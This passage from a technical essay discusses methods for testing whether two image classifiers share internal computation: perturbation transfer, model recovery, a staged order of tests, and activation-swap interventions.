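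Because the search maximises disagreement, it will find some difference between almost any two networks, including two runs of the same network. A difference is informative only if it is larger than the differences between runs, or if it follows a pattern such as the split between textured and smooth areas. The sensitivities are guaranteed to hold only for extremely small changes to an image, and heavy fog changes a photograph much more than that.

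### Do perturbations transfer?

A simpler test is to make a small perturbation that strongly affects one network and apply it to another. If the two are most sensitive to the same image changes, the perturbation should affect the second network too.

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tested models that predict activity in the human brain. Each model combined an image network with a linear readout fitted to brain scans of people looking at photographs. The scans covered three regions that respond strongly to faces, bodies and scenes. Models based on 14 different networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well, so they are a useful parallel to classifiers with matching corruption profiles.

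The models' sensitivities differed greatly. Perturbations too small for people to notice caused large changes in the predictions of the model they were made for, but had little effect on other models. McNeal and Ratan Murty confirmed this by using the Jacobian of each model's predicted responses in 50 small volumes of brain tissue to find the image directions to which the model was most sensitive. The leading directions of different models had a cosine similarity near zero, and the wider sets of 50 directions overlapped little.

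McNeal and Ratan Murty repeated the analysis with adversarially trained networks. The sensitive directions of these networks overlapped more with one another, but only modestly with those of ordinary networks. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained networks also transferred better. Those large enough to have a substantial effect changed the images in recognisable ways, for example by making part of an image look more or less like a face. Random noise of the same size did not have this effect.

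Shared architecture could also explain the greater overlap. All the robust networks were ResNet-50s trained by the same method at different strengths, whereas the 14 ordinary networks had many different architectures. A fair comparison would need several ordinary ResNet-50s, or robust networks of different architectures.

Low overlap is also ambiguous, because two networks could be sensitive to the same kind of detail and still score near zero. For example, two patterns with stripes of the same width and direction have a cosine similarity of zero if one is shifted by a quarter of a stripe cycle. Some of the differences may also come from the readouts, because McNeal and Ratan Murty fitted each one to only 485 photographs. The experiment does show that models can be equally good at predicting a set of responses and still react very differently to tiny changes in the same images.

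### Model recovery

A match between two networks is weak evidence of shared computation if the comparison also matches networks known to differ. Model recovery checks for this. The investigator generates behaviour from a known network, treats it as data from an unknown system, and compares it with several candidates, including the network that produced it. If the comparison often picks the wrong candidate, its results on real data are also untrustworthy.

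Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, did this for judgements of similarity, not for accuracy under corruption. In their task, a person or a network sees three photographs and picks the odd one out. They predicted a network's choices from its activations $X$ through a matrix $W$, which can stretch and mix the network's features. The similarities between images are the entries of $S=XWW^{\mathsf T}X^{\mathsf T}$, and the probability of choosing $a$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

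$$p(a)=\frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T}+e^{S_{ac}/T}+e^{S_{bc}/T}}.$$

The more alike $b$ and $c$ are, the more likely $a$ is to be the odd one out. The constant $T$ controls how random the choices are.

Avitan and Golan first fitted $W$ for 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements and set $T$ so that the simulated choices varied as much as people's. They then used each model in turn to generate new judgements, fitted all 20 models to these from scratch, and checked which one best predicted judgements about images it hadn't been fitted to. Recovery succeeded if that was the model that had generated the judgements, which would happen 5% of the time by chance.

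With a few thousand judgements, the model that had produced the data was correctly identified in less than 20% of simulations. With about 100,000, a typical size for a small experiment, the rate stayed below 50%, and even with 4.2 million it did not reach 80%. Adding ten more candidate models lowered the best result to about 70%. The errors were also systematic, as a ResNet-50 trained on images and captions was often chosen when another model had produced the data.

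Avitan and Golan thought that models with more features might win because their $W$ had more adjustable numbers. But recovery did not improve when they reduced each model's representation to its own top 500 principal components, which made $W$ the same size for every model. A regression analysis pointed to two other causes. Recovery was less reliable when fitting $W$ had greatly changed the geometry of the model that generated the data, and when that model's fitted representation varied along many dimensions. Fitting moved every model's geometry towards that of human judgements, which reduced the differences between the models. Restricting $W$ made recovery more accurate but made the models worse at predicting people's choices.

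These percentages apply to one task and one set of models. The same problem can arise whenever researchers fit a flexible map before comparing networks, as in linear regression and ordinary stitching. Corruption profiles don't require this fitting, but they are short and vary with the seed, so recovery could fail for other reasons.

An investigator could easily check this by training 20 architectures twice each, treating one run as unknown, and seeing whether the most similar adjusted profile belongs to the other run of the same architecture. If it usually doesn't, profiles can't identify even networks that share an architecture and a training recipe. Success would not be enough, though, because an architecture might be recognisable from a single quirk, such as its error rate on pixelated images. Avitan and Golan make a related point about comparisons with people, where the true model is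 never among the candidates.

### An order of tests

When testing whether two classifiers share an internal computation, it makes sense to start with tests that take little effort and then move on to those that require access to activations. The table is for investigators who have already stated whether the claim means the same information, the same geometry or the same causal steps, and which images it covers.

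| Step | Test | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model recovery on networks with known similarities and differences | A comparison that finds a match between almost any two networks |
| 2 | Adjusted profiles on corruptions that overlap little, with repeated training runs and a pool trained on similar images | A match due only to hard corruptions, similar accuracy or similar training images |
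| 3 | Agreement on individual images and wrong labels, corrected for image difficulty | Equal error rates that come from different errors |
| 4 | Band-limited noise, principal distortions and transfer of perturbations | Agreement that exists only because the standard corruptions miss the differences |
| 5 | Several similarity measures on clean and corrupted images, and stitching with invariance-aware training | Similar answers based on different information or geometry |
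| 6 | Interchange interventions in both networks | Similar activations that play different roles |

In step 4, as in step 2, the investigator should use separate training runs to find out how much disagreement is normal.

If two networks fail step 2 or 3 by more than the difference between training runs, they compute different functions. They could still share most of their computation and differ only in a threshold or in their normalisation statistics. A claim only that both networks detect edges in the same way can therefore still be tested in steps 5 and 6, but there is no reason to continue testing a claim that an analysis of one network's failures will carry over to the other. Passing steps 2 and 3 doesn't establish shared internal computation, because two networks can have the same outputs and different hidden layers. Adding noise to the weights can reveal some of these differences,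 as can the comparisons in step 5.

VGG-19 and ResNet-18 already do badly in step 2, mostly because of pixelation, but one training run of each is not enough to be conclusive. Fog may still disrupt the same step in both networks, and an intervention could test this narrower claim directly.

The investigator would record VGG-19's activations for a clear photograph of a bus, then run the network on the foggy version and replace the activations of a few chosen units with the recorded ones. If the answer changes from "barn" to "school bus", the fog caused the error at least partly through those units. The investigator would then look for units in ResNet-18 that represent the same quantity, such as the strength of faint edges, and repeat the swap. The claim of shared computation gains support if these swaps correct the same photographs in both networks and swaps of equally many random units do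 not. Each swap should involve only a few units, because if the investigator replaced everything that one stage passes to the next, the rest of the network would compute its answer for the clear photograph, and the swap would seem to work in any network.
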